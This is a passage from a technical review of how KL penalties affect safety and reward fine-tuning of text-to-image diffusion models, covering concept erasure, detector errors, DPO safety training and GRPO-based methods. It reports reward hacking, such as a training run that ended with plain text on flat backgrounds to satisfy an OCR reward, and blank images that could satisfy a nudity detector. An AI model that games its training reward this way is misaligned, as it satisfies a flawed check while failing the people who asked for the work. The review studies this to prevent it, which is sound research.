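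TILDE's target is defined over a population of prompts that includes benign ones, but its standard training procedure draws only prompts that mention the unwanted concept. When George and colleagues added prompts about related characters to the Pikachu training, accuracy on related prompts rose from 0.76 to 0.84, and Pikachu was still absent from 99% of pictures. Adding general prompts instead raised accuracy to 0.82. Forgetting Pikachu therefore did not require all of the earlier damage, which George and colleagues attribute to leakage through the shared adapter weights.

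Even a perfectly trained model inherits the detector's errors. In the worked example, a benign picture that the detector misclassifies as unsafe becomes less likely relative to other benign pictures by the same factor of $e^3$, or about 20. Suppose a tenth of the benign pictures show swimwear and the detector flags them all. These pictures fall from 6% of the output before training to 0.5% after it. A user would notice less variety, or find that prompts about beaches no longer produce what they ask for. The KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it, and a stronger penalty would bring back the unsafe pictures along with the swimwear.

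The opposite problem occurs when the detector misses unsafe pictures. If it misses a tenth of them, the missed pictures grow from 4% of the output to 6.1%, because they gain a proportional share of the probability that the flagged pictures lose. The total unsafe share is then 8.8% instead of 3.2%. Weakening the penalty further cannot bring the total below 6.25%, which is the missed pictures' share of the output once every flagged picture is gone.

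Another of George and colleagues' Pikachu experiments shows how much the detector matters. They removed the threshold, so every picture carried some penalty according to its similarity to Pikachu. The target was still the reference distribution with an exponential tilt. Pikachu disappeared from every test picture, but accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.08 on related prompts and from 0.88 to 0.49 on general prompts.

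## Experiments that change the KL term

Comparing two models trained identically except for a KL penalty shows what the penalty does. Several recent studies come close to this comparison, and others vary the strength of the penalty, the reference model, or the divergence. The rewards in these studies mostly measure how well an image follows its prompt, so the studies give good evidence about image quality and variety but only indirect evidence about safety.

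### From DPOK to current practice

DPOK (Fan et al., 2023) was an early use of a KL penalty in reinforcement learning for text-to-image models. DDPO, from the same year, maximised the reward without a KL penalty. DPOK's penalty was meant to prevent overfitting to the reward, a form of reward hacking in which a model scores well because of flaws in the training reward, without the intended improvement.

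Text rendering gives a clear example of reward hacking. The usual reward runs text-recognition software (OCR) on the picture and counts the edits needed to turn the recognised text into the requested text. If a shop sign should read "OPEN" but reads "OPEM", it needs one edit in four letters and scores 0.75. The reward measures only the text, not the rest of the picture. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a training run that ended with plain text on flat backgrounds, which fully satisfies this reward.

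The other common reward is GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Most of the experiments below use one of these two rewards to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which predicts a velocity (the direction from picture to noise) instead of the noise itself. The KL penalty is then a squared difference between two velocity predictions, and it works the same way as before.

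### Training with and without the penalty

The cleanest comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, who list results for Flow-GRPO, a 2025 reinforcement-learning method, with and without a KL penalty at almost the same training reward. The last three columns come from DrawBench, a general set of test prompts. Aesthetics predicts how attractive people would find a picture, while ImageReward and PickScore predict how much they would like it as a response to its prompt.

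| Model | Training reward | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval, penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| OCR, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| OCR, penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

Without the KL penalty, every score fell below the original model's, whereas with it two of the three scores ended above the original and the third fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the penalty prevents side effects, because the scores fell on general prompts and the gain in reward was nearly the same with and without the penalty. The figures have no error bars, but the gap in ImageReward is too large to dismiss easily.

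He, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran similar comparisons in *GARDO* and also measured variety as the average distance between pictures generated from the same prompt. The table shows their GenEval runs with two training algorithms, GRPO and DiffusionNFT. HPSv3 is another predictor of human preference.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
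| GRPO, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, penalty | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| DiffusionNFT, no penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| DiffusionNFT, penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| DiffusionNFT, penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

In the two GRPO runs, the penalised model kept almost all of its variety, but it also learned much less, gaining 0.18 on GenEval while the unpenalised model gained 0.31. Stopping the unpenalised run early might also have preserved variety, so comparing the runs after the same number of steps may overstate the penalty's effect.

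The longer DiffusionNFT run gives a fairer comparison, since its reward of 0.90 is close to the unpenalised model's 0.94. The penalty protected predicted quality well, keeping it above the original model's, whereas without the penalty it fell by two fifths. It protected variety only a little, with a 37% drop from the original compared with 46% without the penalty. Training also took three times as long.

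### How strong the penalty can be

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the KL weight in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the RAM algorithm, using three random seeds per setting and the same computing budget for every setting on a given task. Because reward hacking gets worse as training continues, they evaluated each run at the first checkpoint that reached a fixed reward.

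They generated 64 pictures per prompt. Drift is the Fréchet distance between a prompt's pictures before and after training, calculated as in FID. Its values are much larger than ordinary FID scores and should only be compared with one another. Variety is the average distance between a prompt's pictures according to DreamSim, a measure trained to agree with human judgements of similarity. In each cell, the first number is for the task's own test prompts and the second is for DrawBench.

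| Task and KL weight | Drift | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, original model | – | 0.302 / 0.274 |
| GenEval, weight 1 | 133 / 145 | 0.163 / 0.193 |
| GenEval, weight 2 | 117 / 123 | 0.170 / 0.208 |
| GenEval, weight 3 | 113 / 122 | 0.184 / 0.214 |
| OCR, original model | – | 0.258 / 0.274 |
| OCR, weight 2 | 219 / 131 | 0.128 / 0.245 |
| OCR, weight 4 | 138 / 101 | 0.185 / 0.249 |
| OCR, weight 5 | 137 / 97 | 0.192 / 0.252 |

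These GenEval models all reached a reward of 0.95, and the OCR models reached 0.96. A stronger penalty reduced drift and preserved more variety for both task and general prompts. There is no evidence in these results that the penalty caused the damage, but it fell far short of preventing it. At the best GenEval weight, the pictures for general prompts were still 22% less varied than the original model's, although the reward had nothing to do with those prompts.

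Raising the weight further kept the model from reaching the target. With a weight of 4 on GenEval, the reward of every seed peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then declined. On OCR, single runs with weights of 8 and 12 levelled off at 0.950 and 0.923. At the lowest weights in the table, drift varied several times more between seeds than at higher weights, and a single OCR run with a weight of 1 collapsed after its peak. Passaro and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation has a limited effective range.

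That range has no sharp limits. On OCR, a weight of 3 missed the target on at least one seed, although weights of 2, 4 and 5 reached it on all three seeds. The weights also don't transfer between methods. He et al. used 0.01 and 0.04, but their algorithm scales the reward and the penalty differently.

Much of the damage would not show up in average quality scores. In the first 30 steps with a weight of 1, ImageReward on the GenEval prompts rose from 0.84 to 1.12 while variety fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward scores each picture separately, so 64 near-copies of a good picture score as well as 64 different good pictures. Training on such scores doesn't solve the problem either. A DiffusionNFT model trained on several preference scores as well as GenEval had the highest ImageReward of all the models compared, but a variety of only 0.102.

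Passaro and colleagues then kept the KL penalty and added a second term that depends on the finished pictures. In their main version, a picture $x$ earns the extra reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[\rho(x,x')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho(x,y)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is a distance between pictures raised to the power 1.75. The first part rewards a picture for being unlike the model's other pictures, and the second penalises it for being unlike the reference model's.

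Suppose the reference draws spaniels and poodles equally often, the two are a distance of 1 apart, and training has shifted the mix to 90% spaniels. A spaniel then gets a reward of $0.1-0.5=-0.4$ and a poodle gets $0.9-0.5=0.4$. The reward favours poodles until the mix is even again, when both get zero.

At a GenEval reward of 0.96, the best KL-only setting had a variety of 0.174 and a drift of 120. Adding a term of this general kind gave a variety of 0.193 to 0.225 and a drift of 111 to 114. On OCR, adding a term that only rewarded pictures for differing from one another raised variety from 0.192 to 0.224, with the same KL weight and drift. So at a GenEval reward of 0.96, some of the variety lost under a KL penalty can be kept, but not by adjusting the KL weight alone.

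This differs from the theoretical prediction that the ideal model, the tilted optimum, keeps equally rewarded pictures in their original proportions. The difference may be partly because the penalty acts on the denoising path rather than on the finished pictures. Training also starts far from the optimum and, in these experiments, stops as soon as the model reaches the target reward.

### What the penalty prevents a model from learning

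The tilted optimum also implies that a KL penalty will make rare behaviour hard to learn. He et al. tested this with counting. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for one to nine objects, then prompted it for ten or eleven, which the original model almost never got right.

| KL weight | Accuracy, 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
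| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Training lasted 2,000 steps for all three models. The stronger penalty limited learning on the training task and cut accuracy on ten objects to a third of the level under the weaker penalty. The weaker penalty still slowed learning on one to nine objects but barely reduced accuracy on the new numbers. Longer training might have closed some of the gap, because the runs stopped after the same number of steps rather than at the same accuracy.

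Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, compared methods at equal reward and at equal variety. They used the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the reward was the CLIP similarity between image and prompt. Their method follows several denoising paths at once, drops the least promising and branches the best. It first trains only five of the 20 denoising steps and adds more as training continues, which limits how far the model can move from the original without using a KL term.

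The measure of variety was a version of the Inception Score, which rises when individual pictures are easy to recognise and the set is mixed. With variety fixed at 1.285, DPOK reached a reward of 0.358, hardly more than the original model's 0.357, while iADD with a KL penalty reached 0.380. With the reward fixed at 0.38, variety was 1.286 for DPOK and 1.300 for iADD with the penalty. Both methods used KL, so the difference must come from the rest of the training procedure.

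Neupane and colleagues also say that the penalised version of iADD does not match the version without KL. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the figures for the version without KL come from a different comparison, which used matched checkpoints. Its reward there was 0.383 and its variety was 1.304, both almost the same as with the penalty.

Only the success rate on difficult prompts differed much. On the prompts where the original model did worst, 78% of pictures passed a fixed reward threshold without the penalty and 56% with it. The change of protocol may explain some of this gap, but the counting experiment showed a difference in the same direction. Both results suggest that a KL penalty lowers performance mainly on prompts for which the original model seldom produces a good picture.

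In safety training, these would be the most explicit prompts, like the one with 99% unsafe pictures in the earlier worked example.

### Penalising fewer pictures

He et al. argue that a KL penalty is necessary only where the reward is wrong. Their method, GARDO, looks for pictures that the training reward may be overrating by comparing that reward with two other scores, Aesthetics and ImageReward. For each picture, it calculates the share of the batch that the picture beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that it beats on the other two scores. The penalty initially applies to the 10% of pictures with the largest differences, and this percentage adjusts slowly during training.

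GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the KL term passes a small threshold, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest. A third component increases the reward signal for good pictures that are unlike the others in their group.

With only the selective penalty and the resets, the model reached 0.95 on GenEval in 2,000 steps, as fast as training without KL. Its HPSv3 was 8.61 and its variety 19.98, compared with 6.91 and 15.91 for the similar run without KL. Adding the variety bonus raised them to 9.27 and 24.95. The selective penalty and resets together therefore kept most of the protection without slowing training, although HPSv3 remained below the original model's 9.70. The comparison does not separate the effect of penalising fewer pictures from that of the resets.

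GARDO's selection rule would suit safety training. A blank picture gets a perfect score from a nudity detector but a poor one from ImageReward, so GARDO would apply the KL penalty to it. An explicit picture gets a low training reward, so GARDO would usually exempt it from the penalty, letting the model move away from its old behaviour there, as a developer wants.

Zhu and colleagues arrived at a related rule that makes the KL weight for each picture proportional to its training reward. In their experiments, this sped up training with little loss of quality. If the reward were a safety score between 0 and 1, the KL penalty would rise from zero for unsafe pictures to its full weight for safe ones. But the rule would depend entirely on the detector, so a picture wrongly flagged as unsafe would lose the protection of the KL penalty as well as its reward.

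### Changing the reference model

Resetting the reference has a cost that Zhu and colleagues work out for an ideal model. Write $U$ for the unsafety score and $\lambda$ for the strength of the tilt, as before. The first round of training gives $p_1\propto p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda U}$. If $p_1$ becomes the reference for a second round, the result is

$$p_2\propto p_1\,e^{-\lambda U}\propto p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-2\lambda U},$$

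and after $K$ rounds it is $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-K\lambda U}$. Each round looks cautious, because the model stays close to the latest reference. But together, $K$ rounds have the same effect as dividing the KL weight by $K$.

Repeated rounds could help with the explicit prompt whose pictures are 99% unsafe. With $\lambda=3$, the share of unsafe pictures falls to 83% after one round, 20% after two and 1.2% after three. But the effects of the detector's mistakes compound at the same rate. Relative to other benign pictures, a wrongly flagged swimwear picture becomes 20 times less likely after one round and about 8,000 times less likely after three.

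Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in practice. In the run that ended with plain text on flat backgrounds, the moving reference followed the current model too quickly. Their method, Centered Reward Distillation, uses a slowly moving reference to learn from the reward and a separate KL penalty towards the fixed original model. GARDO did not collapse, although it has no fixed reference. It resets its reference after the model has moved very little, long before a round could reach its optimum, so the formula overstates how much each reset adds. Even so, its KL term does not limit the total distance from the original model.

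A fixed reference can cause trouble of its own if it is a poor model. Image generators usually rely on classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$v_{\text{guided}}=v_{\text{no prompt}}+s\,\big(v_{\text{prompt}}-v_{\text{no prompt}}\big).$$

Setting $s=1$ turns guidance off and often makes pictures noticeably worse. Many fast training methods sample without guidance to save computation, and a KL penalty towards the unguided original model then pulls the trained model towards those worse pictures. Zhu and colleagues instead use the original model with guidance at $s=4.5$ as the reference.

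With this reference, the training curves rise faster at smaller KL weights, but the sample images usually look better at larger ones. The final model scored 0.93 on GenEval, and its Aesthetics score of 5.44 was slightly above the original model's 5.39. This result can't be attributed to the choice of reference alone, because the rest of the algorithm was also new. But it suggests a plausible way for a KL penalty to do harm, by making the model reproduce the defects of its reference.

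For safety training, the guided reference is probably better on harmless prompts and worse on explicit ones. Guidance makes a model follow its prompt more closely, so it presumably produces more unsafe pictures when the prompt is explicit. Developers could avoid this conflict by applying the KL penalty only to harmless prompts, or by using a safe model as the reference for unsafe prompts.

### Replacing KL with another divergence

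KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which compare two distributions through their ratio:

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x q(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. When $q$ is the reference, $f(u)=u\log u$ gives reverse KL and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives forward KL. Another member of this family is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$.

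*Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares different f-divergences in direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of pictures in which people preferred one. Jensen–Shannon divergence gave the best compromise between following the prompt, matching human preferences and keeping variety.

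It is less clear that the choice would matter for a safety penalty. Maximising $\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)-\beta D_f(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$, with the probabilities adding up to one, leads to the condition

$$f'\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)=\frac{r(x)-C}{\beta}$$

for every picture that keeps some probability, where $C$ is a constant. The right-hand side depends on the picture only through its reward. For the divergences discussed here, two pictures with the same reward therefore keep their old proportions, just as under reverse KL.

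If a detector gives only two scores, safe and unsafe, the optimal model for any one prompt multiplies the original model's probabilities by one factor for all pictures scored unsafe and by another for all the rest. The final share of pictures scored unsafe determines both factors. When that share is equal, reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon therefore lead to the same distribution, with the same variety and the same losses among wrongly flagged pictures. Their results can differ only because of graded scores, the way a single regularisation weight divides the improvement among prompts, or training that stops short of the optimum.

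The required reward strength does differ between divergences. The next table gives the required ratio of reward to penalty, $\lambda=1/\beta$, for the earlier prompt where 40% of the original pictures are unsafe. The divergences have different scales, so the growth within each column is more informative than the differences between columns.

| Unsafe share after training | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL |
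|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 3.0 | 1.1 | 11.8 |
| 1% | 4.2 | 1.6 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 2.8 | 399 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves much like reverse KL and allows very low rates of unsafe pictures at a moderate penalty. It protects less against blank images. The penalty for always returning a blank is only about four times the penalty for safe substitution (0.69 against 0.16), compared with 27 times under reverse KL. A reward that slightly favoured blanks could overcome this difference much more easily.

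In concept erasure, where the divergence is usually the training goal, Novello and colleagues' framework allows any f-divergence in place of KL. If $\delta$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the means for the unwanted concept and its anchor at one denoising step, three of the possible losses are

$$\text{KL}=\frac{\delta^2}{2},\qquad \text{squared Hellinger}=1-e^{-\delta^2/8},\qquad \chi^2=e^{\delta^2}-1.$$

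KL, squared Hellinger and $\chi^2$ are all zero only when the predictions agree, so an ideal network trained with any of them would end up producing the anchor's images, with the same quality and variety. They differ in how strongly they pull the network toward the anchor during training. The slope of KL is $\delta$, so its pull grows in proportion to the distance between the predictions. The slope of squared Hellinger is $\tfrac{\delta}{4}e^{-\delta^2/8}$, which is 0.22 at $\delta=1$ but only 0.017 at $\delta=6$. The slope of $\chi^2$ grows faster than exponentially.

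These formulas suggest that a Hellinger loss would work best with a close anchor, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat. With a distant anchor, training would be slow and might leave the concept partly intact, but it would disturb the shared weights less. A $\chi^2$ loss would forcefully remove concepts far from their anchors, but with a high risk of unstable training and damaged pictures. Rescaling the loss and stopping training at different times could change these results considerably.

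### What carries over to safety

Safety training probably also changes pictures for unrelated prompts, as training on other narrow rewards does. The effect appeared with several algorithms, and its likely cause, shared weights, applies just as much to a nudity detector as to an OCR reward. A KL penalty probably reduces these changes in safety training too, at least when the training prompts include harmless ones.

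The best KL penalty strength for the GenEval and OCR experiments does not carry over to safety training. In those experiments, the original model's pictures were worth staying close to on every training prompt, but safety training includes some prompts because the original pictures are unacceptable. A weight that merely slows learning on GenEval could leave a safety-trained model producing unsafe pictures.

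The rewards also have different shapes. GenEval and OCR keep rewarding improvement until a picture is correct, so they push on nearly every training prompt. A safety detector should already be satisfied with every picture of a dog in a park, in which case harmless prompts would exert almost no pressure to change. That ought to make safety training gentler on them, but a common detail of GRPO can cancel this advantage. For each prompt, the algorithm generates a group of pictures and converts each reward into an advantage,

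$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose half of a group of dog pictures have an unsafety score of 0.001 and the other half 0.003. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, the same as if half the group had been harmless and half pornographic. Training then pushes just as hard, even though the difference is meaningless. He et al. describe this problem for image rewards in general. When they removed the division from OCR training without KL, variety rose from 18.15 to 19.37 and the reward fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. In a safety-trained model, someone could easily blame the KL term for damage caused by this division.

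None of these experiments trained a model to avoid unsafe pictures and then counted the harmless prompts it refused or altered. Researchers could settle most of the argument about KL by doing this with copies of one model, trained with the same detector, prompts and seeds, changing only the KL weight and including a weight of zero. They would compare the copies at the same rate of unsafe pictures, as Passaro and colleagues compared their models at the same reward, and report any weight at which the model never reached that rate.

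The test prompts should include ordinary requests, such as dogs in parks, and harmless requests close to the forbidden content, such as breastfeeding, surgery, swimwear and classical sculpture. For each prompt, people who did not know which model had made the pictures would record whether the pictures were blank, left out something requested, or were nearly identical to one another. Detecting small effects requires many prompts. For example, distinguishing a failure rate of 2% from one of 4% by the usual statistical standards requires about 1,100 independent prompts per model.

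A second comparison would apply the KL penalty only to unsafe prompts, only to harmless ones, or to both. If failures on harmless prompts fell as the penalty's weight rose, at equal safety, the penalty would be preventing them; if they rose, it would be causing them. If they stayed the same, the cause would have to be something else, most likely the detector, the choice of training prompts or the shared model weights.

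## Experiments that train models on unsafe prompts

Several studies have trained image models on unsafe prompts and then measured how outputs for harmless prompts changed. They varied the training pairs, the rewards and the harmless prompts, and these choices made a large difference to the results. None of the studies varied the KL weight alone.

### How preference optimisation uses the reference model

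Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one preferred ($x^+$) and one rejected ($x^-$). In safety training, the preferred picture is safe and the rejected one is unsafe.

The loss follows from the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty. With a general reward $r$, that optimum is $p^*(x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$. Solving for the reward gives

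$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z.$$

DPO assumes that people prefer $x^+$ with probability $\sigma(r(x^+)-r(x^-))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The unknown $Z$ cancels in the difference. Putting the trained model in place of $p^*$ gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right).$$

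The probability of a finished picture is too hard to compute, so the version for diffusion models uses denoising errors. Let $E_\theta(x)$ be the trained model's error when it predicts the noise added to picture $x$, and $E_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the reference model's error. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(E_{\text{ref}}(x^+)-E_\theta(x^+))-(E_{\text{ref}}(x^-)-E_\theta(x^-))\big]\Big).$$

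This loss uses the reference model as a baseline and has no separate KL term. Training widens the gap in square brackets, which measures how much more the model has improved on the safe picture than on the unsafe one.

In safety data, the safe picture is always preferred, which weakens the role of $\beta$. Under the assumed preference model, a picture that is always preferred must have an infinitely higher reward, and no finite KL penalty can balance that. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the two pictures grows. The value of $\beta$ controls how soon the training signal fades. The signal is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\times\text{gap})$, which starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.01 once $\beta\times\text{gap}$ reaches 4.6. A larger $\beta$ reaches that level with a smaller change to the model, so it limits drift only if training stops at a reasonable point.

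The loss also depends only on the gap between the errors on the safe and unsafe pictures. If training raises the error on the safe picture by 0.01 and the error on the unsafe one by 0.05, the loss falls even though the model gets worse at drawing both. The loss compares the two models only on the training pairs, so any protection for other prompts is indirect.

### AlignGuard and its training pairs

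*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first released as *SafetyDPO*, used DPO to suppress 723 unsafe concepts in seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content. For each concept, a language model wrote captions that used the word in an offensive or violent way, then rewrote each caption to remove the concept. The image model generated a picture from each version. This produced 23,690 pairs of prompts and pictures, of which 15,690 were for training.

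Each pair appears in two loss terms. The first teaches the model to prefer the safe picture when it receives the unsafe prompt. The second teaches it to prefer the same picture when it receives the safe prompt, to preserve ordinary abilities. Liu and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of the seven categories and then merged them into one.

The rewriting step removes every reference to the concept, so the safe captions should contain almost no harmless uses of the concept word. For example, "knife" appears in violent captions but hardly ever in kitchen scenes, although Liu and colleagues give a kitchen with knives as an example of a safe picture. If the model learns to react to the word, it could generate worse images for cooking prompts, much as language models sometimes refuse harmless requests because of their wording. The paper does not test this. Some of its unsafe prompts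 are also debatable, such as a zombie wandering the street or angry workers fighting the police.

Many language models learn to refuse unsafe requests, so Liu and colleagues tried two visual equivalents of a refusal as the preferred picture. One was a plain black image and the other was the unsafe picture with a warning sign on top. The table shows the share of unsafe pictures on the paper's own test prompts, and the FID and CLIPScore on 3,000 everyday captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

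| Preferred picture for unsafe prompts | Unsafe pictures | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no safety training | 51% | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Black image | 21% | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Unsafe picture with warning sign | 16% | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Paired safe picture | 7% | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| Paired safe picture, no safe-prompt term | 16% | 74.82 | 30.78 |

Paired safe pictures did better than black images on all three measures. They removed more unsafe content than warning signs did, but harmed everyday pictures slightly more. A warning-sign picture is mostly the original unsafe picture, which may be why it changed the model less.

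The ratios in the DPO loss may explain the result for black images, which is surprising because a model that always returned black would be perfectly safe. Suppose training raises the probability of a black image from one in a million to one in a thousand. With $\beta=1$, the preferred image's log-ratio is then 6.9 and the training signal has almost vanished, although 999 images in 1,000 are still not black. Making black images common also incurs a large reverse-KL penalty, as the earlier calculation showed, and the DPO loss can become small long before they are common. The training still altered the shared weights, and FID on everyday captions rose by more than 15 points.

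Removing the safe-prompt term damaged everyday pictures and more than doubled the share of unsafe images. The runs with and without this term had the same reference model in their loss, so the reference model alone gave less protection than it did together with harmless training examples. This is what one would expect if the reference model acts only on the training pairs.

### Damage that does not come from the reference term

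Other AlignGuard experiments changed the size of the side effects without changing the DPO objective. A LoRA adapter's rank determines how many independent directions its weight update can have. Raising the rank from 4 to 8 cut the unsafe share from 7% to 3% and raised FID from 70.96 to 73.42. Raising it to 16 did not improve safety further but raised FID to 77.67.

The merging step mattered even more. Averaging the weights of the trained adapters gave an FID of 69.83 and left 14% of pictures unsafe. Merging them with the task vectors method gave an FID of 179.60 and a CLIPScore of 4.80, and left 25% unsafe. Both merges used the same trained adapters, so the choice of loss cannot explain the difference.

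Liu and colleagues also applied Unified Concept Editing, an older method that changes weights by a direct formula, to all 723 concepts. Only 2% of the edited model's pictures were unsafe on the test prompts, but its FID was 245.36 and its CLIPScore 3.06. The model was safe mainly because it could no longer draw what users asked for. A low unsafe rate is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how well the model draws harmless pictures.

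Small differences in these experiments are weak evidence. When Liu and colleagues trained on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, the unsafe share of outputs was 10%, 16%, 17% and 7% respectively. More data should not make a model less safe and then safer, so this pattern suggests considerable variation between runs.

### Later measurements of AlignGuard

Liu and colleagues found in their own tests that AlignGuard barely affected everyday pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Lee and colleagues later included AlignGuard in the benchmark for SPOT, their method of rewriting risky prompts. The table gives each score before and after AlignGuard training. The unsafe rates are for I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The last column gives Liu and colleagues' FID for comparison.

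| Model | Unsafe pictures | CLIPScore | FID, SPOT benchmark | FID, AlignGuard paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36% → 11% | 33.42 → 32.27 | 32.34 → 38.82 | 69.77 → 70.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35% → 12% | 34.95 → 34.41 | 32.78 → 37.54 | 70.45 → 71.99 |
| SDXL | 31% → 8% | 36.05 → 35.12 | 32.36 → 39.98 | 68.90 → 75.20 |

FID rose by 15 to 24% in the SPOT benchmark, compared with 2 to 9% in the AlignGuard paper. The starting FID values differ by a factor of two although both teams used 3,000 COCO captions, so they must have calculated FID differently. Both teams found that FID rose for all three models and that CLIPScore fell by roughly one point.

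SPOT left 6% of I2P pictures unsafe on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an FID of 32.46 and a CLIPScore of 33.36, both almost the same as the original model's. It left 97.7% of the harmless captions unchanged. The damage in AlignGuard was therefore not necessary for its level of safety, which agrees with the SPOT bound. However, SPOT needs a language model and an image checker every time it is used, and anyone who has the image model's weights can run that model without them.

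A third study, *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer loss when it tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 ordinary user prompts before and after SafetyDPO training. After training, the pictures followed their prompts less closely, with ImageReward falling from 0.161 to −0.106 and CLIPScore from 27.5 to 25.9. Their predicted attractiveness hardly changed. The same happened on two other prompt sets.

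Training had less effect on the variety of the pictures. Liu and colleagues compared 2,100 pairs of pictures using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.71 both before and after training, while the average for SDXL fell from 0.62 to 0.59.

### SafeDiffusion-R1's steered reward

DPO learns from pictures made before training begins. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning, so the model learns from pictures it generates during training. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 nudity prompts and more than 7,100 harmless prompts similar to those in GenEval, which tests object counts, colours and positions.

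The usual reward for matching a prompt would encourage explicit pictures for explicit prompts. To avoid this, Kumar and colleagues change the text they score the picture against. They use HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences, to turn pictures and text into vectors of length one. They average the vectors of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and separately average those of three phrases describing nudity or pornography. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the safety direction $v$.

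If a prompt's vector $z_T$ points away from $v$, the method treats the prompt as unsafe. The reward for a picture with vector $z_I$ is then

$$r=\frac{z_I\cdot z_T+\alpha\,z_I\cdot v}{\|z_T+\alpha v\|},\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

For other prompts, the reward is just $z_I\cdot z_T$. The image model always receives the original prompt, and the steering affects only the score.

This reward does not favour blank images, because its first part still favours pictures that resemble what the user asked for. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose $z_T\cdot v=-0.2$, so the denominator is about 1.02. An explicit picture matches the prompt at 0.30 and the safety direction at −0.15, so it scores $(0.30-0.075)/1.02$, or 0.22. A clothed version of the same scene matches at 0.25 and 0.05 and scores 0.27. A blank image matches at 0.05 and 0.02 and scores 0.06.

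Training used GRPO with groups of 16 pictures per prompt. According to Kumar and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards keeps unsafe prompts, whose rewards vary on a different scale, from dominating the updates. This division is less likely to magnify meaningless differences here than with a pure safety score, because pictures for harmless prompts were rewarded for following the prompt.

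### Which model the KL term refers to

Kumar and colleagues give a KL weight of 0.5, which sounds like a strong tie to the original model but probably is not. Their main text describes the term as a check on how far the model moves from the "previous iteration". An appendix uses the phrase "reference policy", but it estimates the divergence as

$$(\rho-1)-\log\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the importance ratio. The paper defines that ratio as the probability of a denoising step under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated the current batch. The estimate is therefore a distance from a recent version of the model. The printed training algorithm has no KL term at all.

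Such a KL penalty would have been very weak for most updates, because the method also clips the ratio $\rho$, removing the incentive to move it more than 0.0001 away from 1. At $\rho=1.0001$, the slope of the penalty would be $0.5\times(1-1/\rho)$, or about 0.00005. For a picture one standard deviation above its group's mean, the slope of the reward term is 1, about 20,000 times as large.

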